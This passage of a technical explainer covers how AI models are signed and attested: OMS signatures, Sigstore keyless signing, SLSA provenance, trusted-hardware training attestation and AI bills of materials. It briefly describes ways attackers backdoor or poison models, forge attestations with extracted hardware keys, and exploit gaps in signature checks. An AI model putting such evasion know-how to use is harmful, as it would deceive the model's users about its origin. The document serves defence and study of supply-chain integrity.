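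Version 1.1.0 added the option `--ignore_unsigned_files`, which is useful when a hub adds its own files to a repository. But with this option on, an attacker could add loading code like that in the fake Qwen2 models, and the signature would still verify. Signers can also exclude files, and the tool now records these exclusions in the signature and applies them automatically during verification. A valid signature may therefore not cover a file that affects the model's behaviour, such as a chat template. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) shows that attackers can exploit this gap.

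Verification can also fail without any attack. IBM tells users of its Granite models to make sure they have downloaded the actual weight files, which Git stores separately, and to exclude Git's own files from the check.

In version 1.0 of the tool, the command-line program could report that verification had passed when it had failed, and it returned the exit code for success. An automated pipeline relying on that code would have accepted altered models. The developers fixed this in version 1.0.1.

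### Keys, certificates and keyless signing

OMS supports several ways of identifying the signer. With a bare key pair, the company has to get the public key to users through a channel that attackers don't control. The key doesn't include a name, so users have to keep track of whose it is. If the company replaces the key, every user needs the new one.

In a certificate, a certificate authority signs a statement that a public key belongs to a named organisation. Users who trust the authority can accept the organisation's new keys without receiving each one in advance. A large organisation can run its own authority. With either bare keys or certificates, the organisation can keep its private key on a hardware device that signs without revealing the key.

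NVIDIA uses a company certificate for the models in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* instructs users to download this certificate from NVIDIA's web service and pass it to the tool. An attacker who controlled both that service and the model downloads could replace the certificate, model and signature together, so users are safer with a certificate they saved earlier.

Keyless signing is the tool's default. Despite the name, it does involve a key pair, but the signer uses it only once. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* outlines the method. For helpdesk-7b, it would work like this:

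1. An employee logs in with Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The login provider issues a token stating that this user is, for example, `release@example.com`. An automated build system can use its own account instead.
2. The tool creates a key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to `release@example.com`. The certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model.
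3. The tool signs the statement and discards the private key.
4. Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, records the signature and the certificate. It returns a timestamp and a proof that the entry is in the log, and the tool adds both to the bundle.

The login provider confirms who the signer is, and the certificate connects that person to the key. The log entry dates the signature, so a user who checks the model a year later can see that the employee signed it while the certificate was valid, even though the certificate has since expired. The user has to specify both the signer's email address and the login provider, because a different provider might issue a token for the same address.

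Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, the same kind of structure that lets one digest cover a whole package. Rekor can prove that an entry is in the log by supplying only the neighbouring digests on the path from that entry to the top of the tree, about log₂ *n* of them for *n* entries. For a billion entries, that is 30 digests, or less than a kilobyte.

Because the log is public, the company can find signatures it didn't authorise. If an employee secretly signed an altered model as `release@example.com`, the log would contain an entry for it. Sigstore describes this as a defence against "a rogue insider", but the log does not block the signature, so someone at the company has to watch for unexpected entries, as Sigstore's instructions recommend.

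Keyless signing requires users to trust Fulcio, Rekor and the login provider, and it also has practical drawbacks. In the interviews for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), one engineer doubted that Sigstore's public service could handle the number of signatures their company needed. Others wanted to sign and verify offline, which the log made difficult. Companies can run a private copy of Sigstore, which the OMS tool has supported since version 1.1.0, but outsiders then have to trust a log that the signer operates.

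### Why one signature covers the whole model

CoSAI recommends a single signed manifest rather than a separate signature for each file. With separate signatures, users would have to download and check several, and the files could get out of sync. Red Hat points out that people could also mix signed files from different releases. If helpdesk-7b 1.1 came with a corrected chat template, an attacker could replace it with the template from 1.0, and both the old template and the new weights would have valid signatures. An OMS signature prevents this because each signed manifest contains the digest of only one version of the template. The attacker could still offer the complete 1.0 release with its original signature.

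Signing the model as one large file would also prevent mixing, but a list of digests lets the tool hash files in parallel and report which one has changed. CoSAI also wants users to be able to check only the files they need, for example when a repository offers the same weights in several formats. By default, though, a missing file makes the whole check fail. Hash functions can read a file piece by piece, which weakens Red Hat's objection that checking a single large file would require loading it all into memory.

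CoSAI describes three maturity levels for organisations that sign models:

- **Level 1, basic artifact integrity:** The company treats the model as a set of opaque files and signs them.
- **Level 2, signature chaining and lineage:** Signatures also link the model to what it came from. For helpdesk-7b, this would include the open model that the company fine-tuned.
- **Level 3, structured attestations, provenance and policy:** The company signs machine-readable claims about the model's development and properties, and software uses them to decide automatically whether the model may run.

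An OMS signature on its own meets level 1. For the higher levels, CoSAI suggests adding fields to the OMS statement, such as one for a model card. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion on the project's website, ralphbean argues for keeping most other claims in separately signed statements, so that people can add scan and test results later without invalidating the original signature.

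### OMS and Cosign

Cosign is Sigstore's tool for signing software containers, and it can also sign models packaged in the OCI format. Sigstore's documentation shows that Cosign signs a short text identifying a package in a registry. For helpdesk-7b, this text would contain the package digest `a91c…`. Cosign and OMS can both use keyless signing, but they protect different things.

| | OMS | Cosign on an OCI package |
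|---|---|---|
| What the signature covers | Paths and digests of the model's files | The digest of the package's manifest |
| Where the signature usually is | In a file beside the model | In the registry, attached to the package |
| The company repacks the same files in another format | The signature remains valid | The company has to sign the new package |
| Someone alters a file after unpacking | Verification fails | Cosign does not detect it |
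| Someone changes the description in the configuration object | OMS does not detect it | The signature does not match the new package |

A Cosign check is quick because it reads only the manifest, which is about 2 KB for helpdesk-7b. The registry client then checks the layers against the manifest as it downloads them. OMS has to hash all 14 GB of model files, but it can do so after they are unpacked, just before the model loads.

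A company can use both. In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean advises storing the model's files as layers and attaching the OMS bundle through the registry. A modified version of the tool, documented in securesign's *Model Transparency*, can sign a package directly in the registry and check whether files on disk match the package.

Neither signature shows which registry a copy came from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that if a publisher uploads the same signed package to two registries, both copies have identical signatures. People can therefore use mirrors safely, but a company that allows downloads only from its own registry has to enforce that rule by other means.

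### Adoption

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the tool on 4 April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) reported that the format became a specification on 25 June. Some organisations were using signatures in an experimental format on production systems before the stable release, and version 1.0.1 had to restore support for those signatures.

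NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a "Signed" badge on a page for Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature is NVIDIA's, so it shows that NVIDIA published these files, but not that they match Meta's original release. NVIDIA's software for running models compares checksums automatically, but users have to verify the signature themselves. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) also finds that publishers have begun signing models, but checks at the point of use are still manual.

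IBM signs Granite models with the keyless method and its own login provider, though it still calls the feature experimental. Google tried a different approach with its model hub, Kaggle. In the version described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Kaggle signs each model during upload under the uploader's identity, so authors don't have to do anything extra. OpenSSF says at one point that it has "integrated" OMS into Kaggle, but both OpenSSF and HiddenLayer also call the work an experiment and a prototype. Such a signature would prove which account uploaded the model. A user would still have to know which account belongs to, say, Meta, and anyone who stole that account's password could get a malicious model signed automatically.

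Hugging Face has no OMS signing feature, according to ralphbean, although authors can upload a bundle like any other file. The hub supports signed Git commits, which record who made a change to a repository. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) included these commits in a study of signing rates, but the researchers had to rely on Hugging Face's website to check them because the hub did not publish users' keys. The study predates OMS, and nobody appears to have published a count of OMS-signed models on any public hub. Announcements from a few large companies are therefore little evidence of how many of the more than three million models on Hugging Face are signed.

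### Whether a published hash would be enough

Some developers consider model signing unnecessary because a publisher can post the model's hash instead. The core of an OMS signature is itself a list of hashes, which the root digest reduces to one, so someone who has the correct root digest from a trustworthy source can verify that release of helpdesk-7b without a signature.

Users need the correct digest, but an intruder can replace one posted next to the model. The company could post it on a separate website, but users would have to go back there for every new version. With a signature, they need to get the company's public key or identity only once and can use it to check all later releases. Linux distributions have long combined digests and signatures. Ubuntu, for example, publishes a signed list of hashes for its downloads. OMS similarly signs a list of hashes for a folder of model files,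 and with keyless signing it adds a public record of who signed and when.

A signature offers little protection to users who don't expect one. CoSAI says nobody can pass off a model as another producer's if that producer signs all its models. But even if OpenAI had signed its Privacy Filter, the fake would have fooled anyone who didn't look for a signature.

### Stolen keys and dishonest signers

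A thief who steals a company's long-term private key can sign any model in its name until users stop accepting the key. Google (2025) argues that the average developer does not want to manage such keys or replace them after a theft. Keyless signing greatly reduces this risk, since the private key exists only briefly and its certificate soon expires. But an attacker who takes over the login for `release@example.com` can obtain a new certificate and sign as the company. Stolen cloud credentials, such as those collected in the July break-in at Hugging Face, might also let an intruder sign as an automated build system. These signatures would appear in the log but would still verify, so the company would have to tell users which digests to reject.

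In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' software while the company was building it, and SolarWinds then signed the result itself. CoSAI wrongly cites the attack as an example of a leaked signing key. Short-lived keys would not have prevented it. A model developer has the same problem if an attacker controls its training or packaging system.

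A dishonest publisher can produce a valid signature without stealing anything. Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who adds a backdoor while converting a model can sign the result as validly as an honest converter. CoSAI's answer is that signatures make signers accountable, because users can stop trusting an identity that makes a false claim. Investigators can also use the transparency log to look up what else that identity has signed.

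This works best against publishers with a reputation to lose. The attackers behind the fake Qwen2 models used several accounts, and attackers like them could create a new identity for every upload and still produce valid signatures. Users can protect themselves by accepting only identities they already have reason to trust, but this also excludes many honest volunteers.

### Weakening algorithms

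Signatures are secure only as long as nobody can solve the mathematical problems behind them, and future quantum computers could solve some of these problems. The US standards agency NIST therefore published two standards in August 2024, FIPS 204 and FIPS 205, for post-quantum signatures, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers.

The OMS tool does not yet offer post-quantum signatures. Sigstore's *model_signing.signing* documentation for version 1.1.1 lists keyless signing and signing with private keys, certificates or hardware devices. The private keys are elliptic-curve keys, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break, and hardware keys must use one of three standard elliptic curves. The modified version from securesign has the same restriction on hardware keys and mentions no post-quantum option either. The documentation allows for other signing methods. Since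 OMS accepts many kinds of keys and certificates, adding a method may not require a new format.

If attackers could break the signature algorithm, they could forge the company's signature on any model. Users who had recorded the root digest `d40b…` would still be safe, because checking it relies only on the hash function. It would be worse if attackers had a practical way to find a second file with a given digest, because they could then replace a file while the signed list, the signature and any recorded digests still matched.

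Publishers can replace a weak signature without changing the model, because the bundle is a separate file. They would verify the files again and sign the list with a stronger algorithm. Many older models have no active publisher to do this. For keyless signatures, a log entry from before the algorithm failed could still show that the signature was genuine, if users can trust the log's records. Rekor signs those records too, so its operators would have to re-sign them with a stronger algorithm before attackers could forge them.

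## Attesting how a model was trained

Neither the package digest nor the signature of helpdesk-7b proves which data the company trained it on, so users who want such evidence need an attestation. People use the term "model attestation" for three different things, depending on who or what signs:

- The company can state that it trained helpdesk-7b on dataset `6ef5…` and sign the statement. This is as reliable as the company.
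- The platform that ran the training can record what went in and what came out, and sign the record with its own key. The company can't falsify the record unless it controls the platform.
- The hardware can sign a digest of the software it ran, using a key that its manufacturer vouches for. The platform's operator can't falsify this without breaking into the hardware.

### The claimant model

CoSAI recommends the "claimant model", in which every statement about a model comes from an identified party. It distinguishes three kinds of claim:

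| Kind of claim | General form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | A attests that model X has this digest | The company attests that helpdesk-7b has the root digest `d40b…` |
| Provenance | A attests that process P produced X from inputs I | The training platform attests that it fine-tuned an open model on dataset `6ef5…` |
| General property | A attests that X has property P | A testing firm attests that helpdesk-7b answers 91% of a test set correctly |

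Users first decide whether they trust the signer to make this kind of claim, then check the signature. A valid signature from an unknown testing firm proves only that the firm made the claim.

Platforms and processors can't observe the facts behind some claims. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) separates properties that a program can compute, such as accuracy on a test set, from those it can't, such as where a dataset came from. Hardware can attest the accuracy, but users need a certificate of the dataset's origin from someone they trust, such as the institute that published the dataset.

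An insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, so CoSAI recommends an attestation at both points. If the two attestations contain different digests, investigators know that the model changed in between.

### Provenance statements and SLSA levels

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an OpenSSF framework for protecting the process that turns source code into finished software. Its provenance format is an in-toto statement, like an OMS signature, but with a different predicate. A shortened statement for helpdesk-7b, with invented values, could look like this:

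```json
"subject": [{"name": "helpdesk-7b", "digest": {"sha256": "d40b…"}}],
"predicate": {
  "buildDefinition": {
    "buildType": "fine-tuning/v1",
    "externalParameters": {"epochs": 3, "learningRate": "0.00002"},
    "internalParameters": {"gpuCount": 8},
    "resolvedDependencies": [
      {"name": "base model",            "digest": {"sha256": "8d1f…"}},
      {"name": "support conversations", "digest": {"sha256": "6ef5…"}},
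      {"name": "training code",         "digest": {"gitCommit": "27ce…"}}
    ]
  },
  "runDetails": {
    "builder": {"id": "training.example.com"},
    "metadata": {"invocationId": "run-118"}
  }
}
```

The external parameters are the settings the user chose, and the internal parameters are those the platform chose. The dependencies are the inputs, each with a digest. The builder is the platform that ran the job. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* advises treating this schema as "an exchange contract", not as a way to produce evidence. Anyone can fill in the fields, so their reliability depends on who filled them in.

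SLSA's *Build* therefore defines levels according to how the provenance comes about. SLSA wrote them for ordinary software, but they carry over to a training run:

| Level | What it would require for helpdesk-7b | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | The training system automatically records who ran the job, how, and with which main inputs | Mistakes, such as using an old version of the dataset |
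| L2 | A hosted training platform, not an engineer's workstation, generates and signs the record | Changes to the model after training |
| L3 | The platform also keeps jobs from influencing one another and keeps its signing key out of reach of the training code | Tampering during training by insiders, other customers or thieves with stolen credentials |

At L1, the record may be unsigned and incomplete, and SLSA calls it "trivial to bypass or forge". At L3, an attacker can forge the record only by exploiting a flaw in the platform, which most adversaries can't do. But even at L3, if a training script deliberately inserts a backdoor, the platform runs it like any other input and correctly records its version.

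An older version of the SLSA specification states that "there is no option but to trust the builder", although an outsider can sometimes check ordinary software by repeating a reproducible build and comparing digests. Model weights generally aren't reproducible, as the Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* notes. One reason is that graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in varying order, which causes different rounding errors that grow over thousands of training steps. An auditor who repeats the training of helpdesk-7b will probably get slightly different weights and a completely different digest, so evidence of how the model was trained has to come from the original run.

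Sigstore has a proof of concept that generates SLSA provenance for models trained on GitHub Actions or Google Cloud. Its examples use CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images, so they show that the format works for models but don't test it on a training run with hundreds of GPUs.

SLSA recommends its provenance format but doesn't require it, and no format has become standard for models. One proposal, draft-sharif-ai-model-lifecycle-attestation, is an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The draft has no official standing unless an IETF working group adopts it.

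### Linking documents through the root digest

If all statements about helpdesk-7b have the root digest `d40b…` as their subject, users can find them and combine them:

| Document | Possible signer | Content |
|---|---|---|
| OMS signature | The company | Files and their digests |
| SLSA provenance | The training platform | Inputs, settings and platform |
| AI SBOM | The company | Datasets, models and software in the release |
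| Test result | A customer's quality team | Scores on the customer's own tests |

A user hashes the files on disk, computes the root digest and looks for statements whose subject is that digest. An attacker can't reuse the provenance record of a more trustworthy model, because that record's subject is a different digest.

The shared digest doesn't guarantee that the documents agree. The company's AI SBOM could list a cleaned-up dataset while the platform's provenance lists the raw one. If both documents give dataset digests, software can detect the contradiction. Without the provenance, users would have only the company's account of the training data.

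ralphbean suggests collecting all the statements in one file, `model.sigstore.jsonl`, with one signed bundle per line. The hub, a customer's security team and its testers could each add a line. The company's original signature has to leave this growing file out, so it doesn't reveal whether someone has deleted a line. As with attachments in a registry, ralphbean leaves it to users to require the statements they need.

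A root digest is also a practical problem for training platforms. It covers the complete release, including the tokenizer and chat template, but the platform may have produced only the weights. If the company adds the chat template a week later, `d40b…` doesn't exist yet when the platform signs its record. The company can assemble the release on the platform, or the platform can attest the weight files separately, in which case users have to match the files' digests with the OMS list.

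### AIBoMGen, a platform as witness

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a prototype training platform that signs a record of every job. It works like this:

1. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and training settings through a web interface for programs (an API). The API is the only way in. Users can't log in to the machines or run their own scripts.
2. A scheduler assigns the job to a worker, which downloads the inputs.
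3. The worker trains the model in a container with minimal privileges and a read-only file system. It records the settings, the container's software and the use of computing resources.
4. The worker computes SHA-256 digests of the inputs and outputs, including the dataset, the base model, the trained model and the logs.
5. It puts the digests into an in-toto link file, which lists what went into a step and what came out, and signs it.
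6. It generates an AI SBOM that refers to the link file, signs that too, and uploads everything to storage that only the platform can write to.

Anyone checking a model can use four API calls. One checks the AI SBOM's format and signature together with the link file. Another checks only the link file, for people who don't have the AI SBOM. A third compares a single uploaded file, such as a dataset, with the digest in the link file. The last fetches all of a job's files from storage and hashes them again, which reveals changes since training. The platform runs these checks itself, so a compromised platform could return false results. Users can instead check the signatures themselves with the platform's public key.

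The researchers measured the cost on one machine with an AMD Ryzen 7 5800H processor and a GeForce RTX 3060 graphics card:

| Passes through the dataset | Training time | Time to produce the record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.1 s | 0.39 s |
| 10 | 23.9 s | 0.35 s |
| 25 | 58.5 s | 0.39 s |
| 50 | 114.7 s | 0.38 s |
| 100 | 230.8 s | 0.38 s |

Making the record took 3% as long as the shortest training run and 0.2% as long as the longest. But the test varied only the length of training, which doesn't affect the size of a model's files, and larger files take longer to hash. In *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), measuring a single answer from a 15 GB language model took 27 seconds, nearly all of which must have been spent hashing the model. For helpdesk-7b, half a minute would still be short compared with hours of training.

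A bigger drawback is that the platform accepts only pre-approved jobs in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, for classification and regression on tables and images, so it couldn't train helpdesk-7b. It restricts jobs because a user who could run arbitrary code on a worker might falsify the record. Vandendriessche and colleagues present the platform as a reference design and don't intend it for production.

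They also list threats that remain:

- A model file submitted for further training could contain code that gets past TensorFlow's safe loading mode.
- An attacker who breaks out of the container could change the training or the record.
- A flaw in the API or the worker software could let someone train a model without any record.
- A thief with the platform's signing key could forge records. The prototype uses one key pair for all customers.
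- An attacker who takes over a user's login could get at that user's files, and the platform doesn't raise an alarm about suspicious activity.
- A poisoned dataset in the correct format passes all the checks.

The paper's abstract says that the platform "reliably detects unauthorized modifications to all artifacts". Its threat evaluation analyzes possible attacks but doesn't report any attempts to carry them out.

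The platform can provide neutral attestation only if someone other than the model's developer runs it. The researchers imagine a government consumer protection agency backing such a service.

### How hardware attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and its administrator. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the rest of the machine never receives. Intel's SGX creates small protected areas, called enclaves, for single programs. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, so ordinary software can run in them unchanged.

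A TEE can also prove to outsiders what it is running. For a training run, this takes five steps:

1. When the TEE starts, the hardware hashes the software in it. The result, *m*, is called the measurement.
2. The software inside hashes the dataset and other inputs, trains the model and hashes the result.
3. It passes these digests to the hardware, with a challenge *c*, a value from whoever requested the attestation. The challenge prevents anyone from reusing an old answer.
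4. The hardware signs all of this with its attestation key *sk*. The signed statement is called a quote: *q* = Sign(*sk*, *m* ‖ *H*(inputs) ‖ *H*(outputs) ‖ *c*).
5. The verifier checks that the manufacturer has certified the key, that *m* belongs to the expected software, and that the digests match the files.

Intel TDX signs in two stages. The processor first authenticates its report with a shared-secret code, which outsiders can't check. An enclave on the same machine, called the quoting enclave, then checks the code and turns the report into a quote with a public-key signature.

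The measurement is useful only if someone has examined the measured software. A TEE can also attest a program that ignores the dataset and outputs weights from somewhere else. Verifiers therefore need the program's source code, or a statement from someone who has read it, and a way to confirm that this code produces the measurement *m*.

### Laminator and its successor

Laminator, a system by Duddu and colleagues, runs training in an SGX enclave and signs digests of the dataset, the model's architecture, the training settings and the finished model. It hashes each file while reading it into protected memory and uses those same bytes for training, so nobody can replace the file between the check and the training. Other enclaves attest a model's accuracy or the make-up of its dataset, for example the proportion of women, without revealing the data.

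Attestation added at most 0.32% to training time and 0.35% to the time for measuring accuracy. It added between 40% and 3,955% to the time for single predictions, because producing a quote takes up to about 30 milliseconds and the smallest model needed less than one millisecond per prediction. The researchers suggest attesting a signing key once and then signing each prediction in software. They report the remaining overhead as 0.17% to 1.17%, but the times in the same table give 17% to 117%, so the reported figures are apparently ratios with a percent sign added. For the smallest model, checks added 0.88 milliseconds to a prediction that took 0.75 milliseconds.

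These percentages are all relative to the same work in an enclave without attestation, so they exclude the overhead of SGX itself. Laminator also runs only on the CPU, not on GPUs. Its largest test model had 14.7 million parameters, about a 500th as many as helpdesk-7b. A text model with only two million parameters took almost two and a half days to train.

PAL\*M, which shares three authors with Laminator, extends the approach to language models. It combines Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100, a GPU that can encrypt its traffic to and from the processor and attest its own firmware. Chantasantitam and colleagues had to protect large datasets, which don't fit into protected memory and stay on an ordinary disk. If the system hashed the dataset only once, at the start, the machine's operator could swap records afterwards. The system therefore has to hash each record when training uses it, but training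 software reads records in random order, and an ordinary hash depends on the order.

PAL\*M uses a multiset hash, which doesn't. For one pass through a dataset of *n* records *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, it computes:

*h*(*d*₁ ‖ 1) × *h*(*d*₂ ‖ 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ ‖ *n*) mod *q*

where *h* turns each record into a large number and *q* is a 2048-bit prime. The product is the same in any order. Including each record's number stops the operator from supplying record 7 when the software has asked for record 12.

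Fine-tuning Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, took 262 minutes with these checks and 258 without. Across three language models, the system added between 0.1% and 2.3% to fine-tuning time. Dataset preparation slowed down more, taking 379 seconds instead of 236 in one test, because the multiset hash takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record and the preparation itself takes not much longer. The baseline was again a machine that already used a TEE.

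These results suggest that hardware attestation is practical for a model the size of helpdesk-7b. They don't extend to the largest models, which developers train on thousands of GPUs. PAL\*M ran on one GPU and leaves training across several machines to future research.

### Atlas

Laminator can attest separate steps, and verifiers can combine the results. Atlas, from Intel's research division, links the steps as they happen. In the design by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, each company that processes the data or the model runs an attestation program alongside its own software. The program hashes everything that enters and leaves a step and signs the digests with a key generated in a TEE. It also includes the digest of the previous step's attestation. If *A*ₖ is the attestation for step *k*, then:

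*A*ₖ = Sign(*sk*ₖ, *H*(inputsₖ) ‖ *H*(outputsₖ) ‖ *m*ₖ ‖ *H*(*A*ₖ₋₁))

Nobody can later remove or replace a step without breaking the link to the next one. A user could trace helpdesk-7b back from its release through the fine-tuning to the cleaning of the support conversations. The chain would go back only to the first company that took part. If the developer of the open base model didn't use Atlas, the chain would include the base model's digest but not its history.

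The prototype works with Kubeflow, a system for managing machine-learning jobs, and stores its attestations in a modified version of the Rekor transparency log. Their format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) and was first used to document the origin of photos and videos. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the format to datasets, software and models.

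Spoczynski and colleagues tested the prototype by fine-tuning the older language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. They report a training overhead of less than 8%, mostly from writing the records. They call this analysis preliminary and don't give the individual times, so it is weaker evidence than the figures for PAL\*M.

Atlas also leaves gaps in the evidence. It uses Intel TDX, which doesn't extend to GPUs by itself, and the Atlas paper acknowledges that support for GPU attestation was still a problem. Most of a training run on an ordinary GPU therefore happens outside the protected area. Chantasantitam and colleagues add that Atlas hashes datasets as whole files, so an operator could change records on the disk after the check. Vandendriessche and colleagues criticise it for not producing AI SBOMs in a standard format.

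### AICert

AICert, from the French company Mithril Security, uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) instead of a TEE. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* describes a TPM as a secure component that stores measurements of the software a machine loads. It keeps them in registers that programs can add to but not overwrite. To add an item *x*, the TPM replaces the register's value *r* with *H*(*r* ‖ *H*(*x*)), so the final value depends on every item and on their order.

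Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* describes how the tool fine-tunes a model:

1. It rents a virtual machine and starts a fixed operating system image. The TPM measures the firmware and software as they load.
2. It hashes the base model, dataset and settings into register 14.
3. It runs the fine-tuning in a container without internet access.
4. It hashes the results into register 8.
5. It requests a quote with all the register values and returns it to the developer as a certificate.

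AICert's software can check the registers for the operating system, because their correct values are known in advance. Users have to compare the digests of the inputs and outputs themselves. The instructions identify versions of models and datasets by SHA-1 digests. Researchers have been able to make different files with the same SHA-1 digest since 2017, so a dishonest developer might try to prepare harmless and harmful versions of a file that share a digest.

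A TPM records which software started but doesn't shield it from the machine's operator. AICert's TPM is also virtual, so the cloud provider simulates it in software. Mithril Security acknowledges that users have to trust the cloud provider, as well as AICert's operating system and server.

AICert covers only fine-tuning, so its certificate would show what the company added to helpdesk-7b but not what the open base model had learned before. Somebody would still have to obtain the fine-tuning dataset and read it to check for copyrighted or private data. Millet therefore goes too far in *AICert v1.0* by writing that developers can use the tool to prove that they didn't train a model on such data.

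The software repository for Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023) claims "no slowdown" but gives no measurements. By default, the tool rents a Microsoft Azure machine with an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor. The repository warns against using AICert in production, and in May 2025 its code was almost a year old.

### Attacks on the hardware

Hardware attestation depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. Anyone who extracts the key can sign a quote for a training run that never happened, with any measurement and digests they choose, and it will pass every check. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that leaked attestation keys would undermine Laminator. Atlas and PAL\*M both exclude physical attacks from the threats they consider. PAL\*M also checks its protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for logical flaws, but this check assumes that the hardware works as intended.

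Researchers have since carried out such attacks. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker inserts a small device between a computer's memory modules and their slots. TEE.fail works because current TEEs encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes, so an attacker who watches the traffic can gradually work out secrets. Battering RAM makes several addresses point to the same place in memory. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail's developers extracted the complete key that certifies quotes on Intel TDX, the technology that Atlas and PAL\*M use.

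New software can't fix the deterministic encryption, because it is built into the processor. But the attacks require someone to open the machine, which *TEE Anchor* notes is much harder in a guarded data centre.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* presents an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that uses only software and needs no physical access. The attacker runs their own code on the processor's security component and reads out the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. With this seed, an attacker can make an outdated machine appear to have the latest security updates. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites three other attacks from 2025: WireTap against SGX, TDXploit against TDX and Heracles against SEV-SNP.

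Using a GPU adds components that could fail. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a verifier needs both an Intel quote for the virtual machine and an NVIDIA report for the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes that the virtual machine has full control over the GPU's configuration, so the GPU's protection depends on the virtual machine's. If an attacker can forge the Intel quote, a genuine NVIDIA report doesn't help much, because nothing reliable connects that GPU to the training run.

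Hardware attestation is still useful, because forging a quote takes far more skill than writing a false model card, and most attackers can't do it. But Mithril Security calls its certificates "irrefutable", and that word doesn't fit any of these systems. As with a broken signature algorithm, a transparency log can limit the damage by showing which attestations were made before an attack became known, although someone may have used the attack in secret before then.

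Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need for trusted hardware. They let a developer prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data, but they are still far too slow for language models. Duddu and colleagues cite a system that took 72 seconds to run logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in machine learning, once through about 260,000 records. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a time of about 15 minutes for a single training step of VGG11, an image model from 2014.

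### What a verifier has to trust

| Design | Whose key signs | What the verifier has to trust | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed claim | The developer's | The developer's honesty and care with its keys | Any |
| SLSA Build L3 | The training platform's | The platform's operator and its separation of jobs and keys | Any |
| AIBoMGen | The platform's | The operator, the API, the containers and one signing key | Used but not attested |
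| AICert | The cloud provider's virtual TPM | The cloud provider and Mithril Security's software | Used but not attested |
| Laminator | The Intel processor's | Intel, the enclave's program and any outside certifiers | None |
| Atlas | A key generated in the TEE | Intel, Atlas's software and the operator of the log | Not attested |
| PAL\*M | The Intel processor's, with a report from the NVIDIA GPU | Intel, NVIDIA and the program in the virtual machine | Attested |

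With Laminator, Atlas and PAL\*M, the verifier also has to trust that nobody has physically tampered with the machine. Whether that is reasonable depends on who owns the machine. If the company trains helpdesk-7b in its own server room, it has the physical access needed for an attack like TEE.fail. A record from its own training platform wouldn't add much either, because the company controls both the platform and its key. If the company rents the machines, it would normally need the cloud provider's help to falsify a hardware quote. A customer who doubts the company's word therefore gains most from an attestation when an independent provider ran the training.

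## What an AI bill of materials records

An attestation can show that helpdesk-7b came from a particular training run, but its digests mean little to a customer who doesn't know what they stand for. A bill of materials describes what went into the model. Software developers borrowed the idea from manufacturing, where a bill of materials lists a product's parts, and several groups have since adapted it to AI.

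### What an ordinary software bill of materials leaves out

An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, including the components of those components. Companies mainly use it to find which of their systems contain a library with a newly discovered flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organisations published the current baseline for SBOMs on 29 July 2026.

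CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) has 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself: its author, signature, version and timestamp, the name and version of both the data format and the tool, and the stage of development at which the author generated it. Eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash value and hash algorithm. The signature and the two hash fields were not in the 2021 baseline.

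CISA adds six practices. SBOM authors should cover all components, issue a new SBOM with every release, correct errors promptly, use a machine-readable format, deliver the SBOM to those who need it, and state explicitly when information is missing.

Suppose helpdesk-7b comes with version 5.1.0 of Transformers. When Pluto Security disclosed the configuration-file flaw in June, a customer with an SBOM could have searched it and found that helpdesk-7b was affected.

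But an SBOM can meet the whole baseline and still leave out most of the model. CISA lets SBOM authors exclude files that aren't code, which could mean the weights and the training data. Its hash fields apply to "executable" components. Its dependency field covers components that another component needs to operate, and helpdesk-7b can run without the original base model or the support conversations. No field is meant for training settings or evaluation results. CISA acknowledges that AI systems may need further information, but refers readers to separate G7 guidance.

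### The G7's 50 elements

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group released *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* with the European Commission in May 2026. It contains 50 elements, grouped into seven clusters, that supplement the general baseline.

| Cluster | Elements | What it describes | Most relevant to tampering and poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
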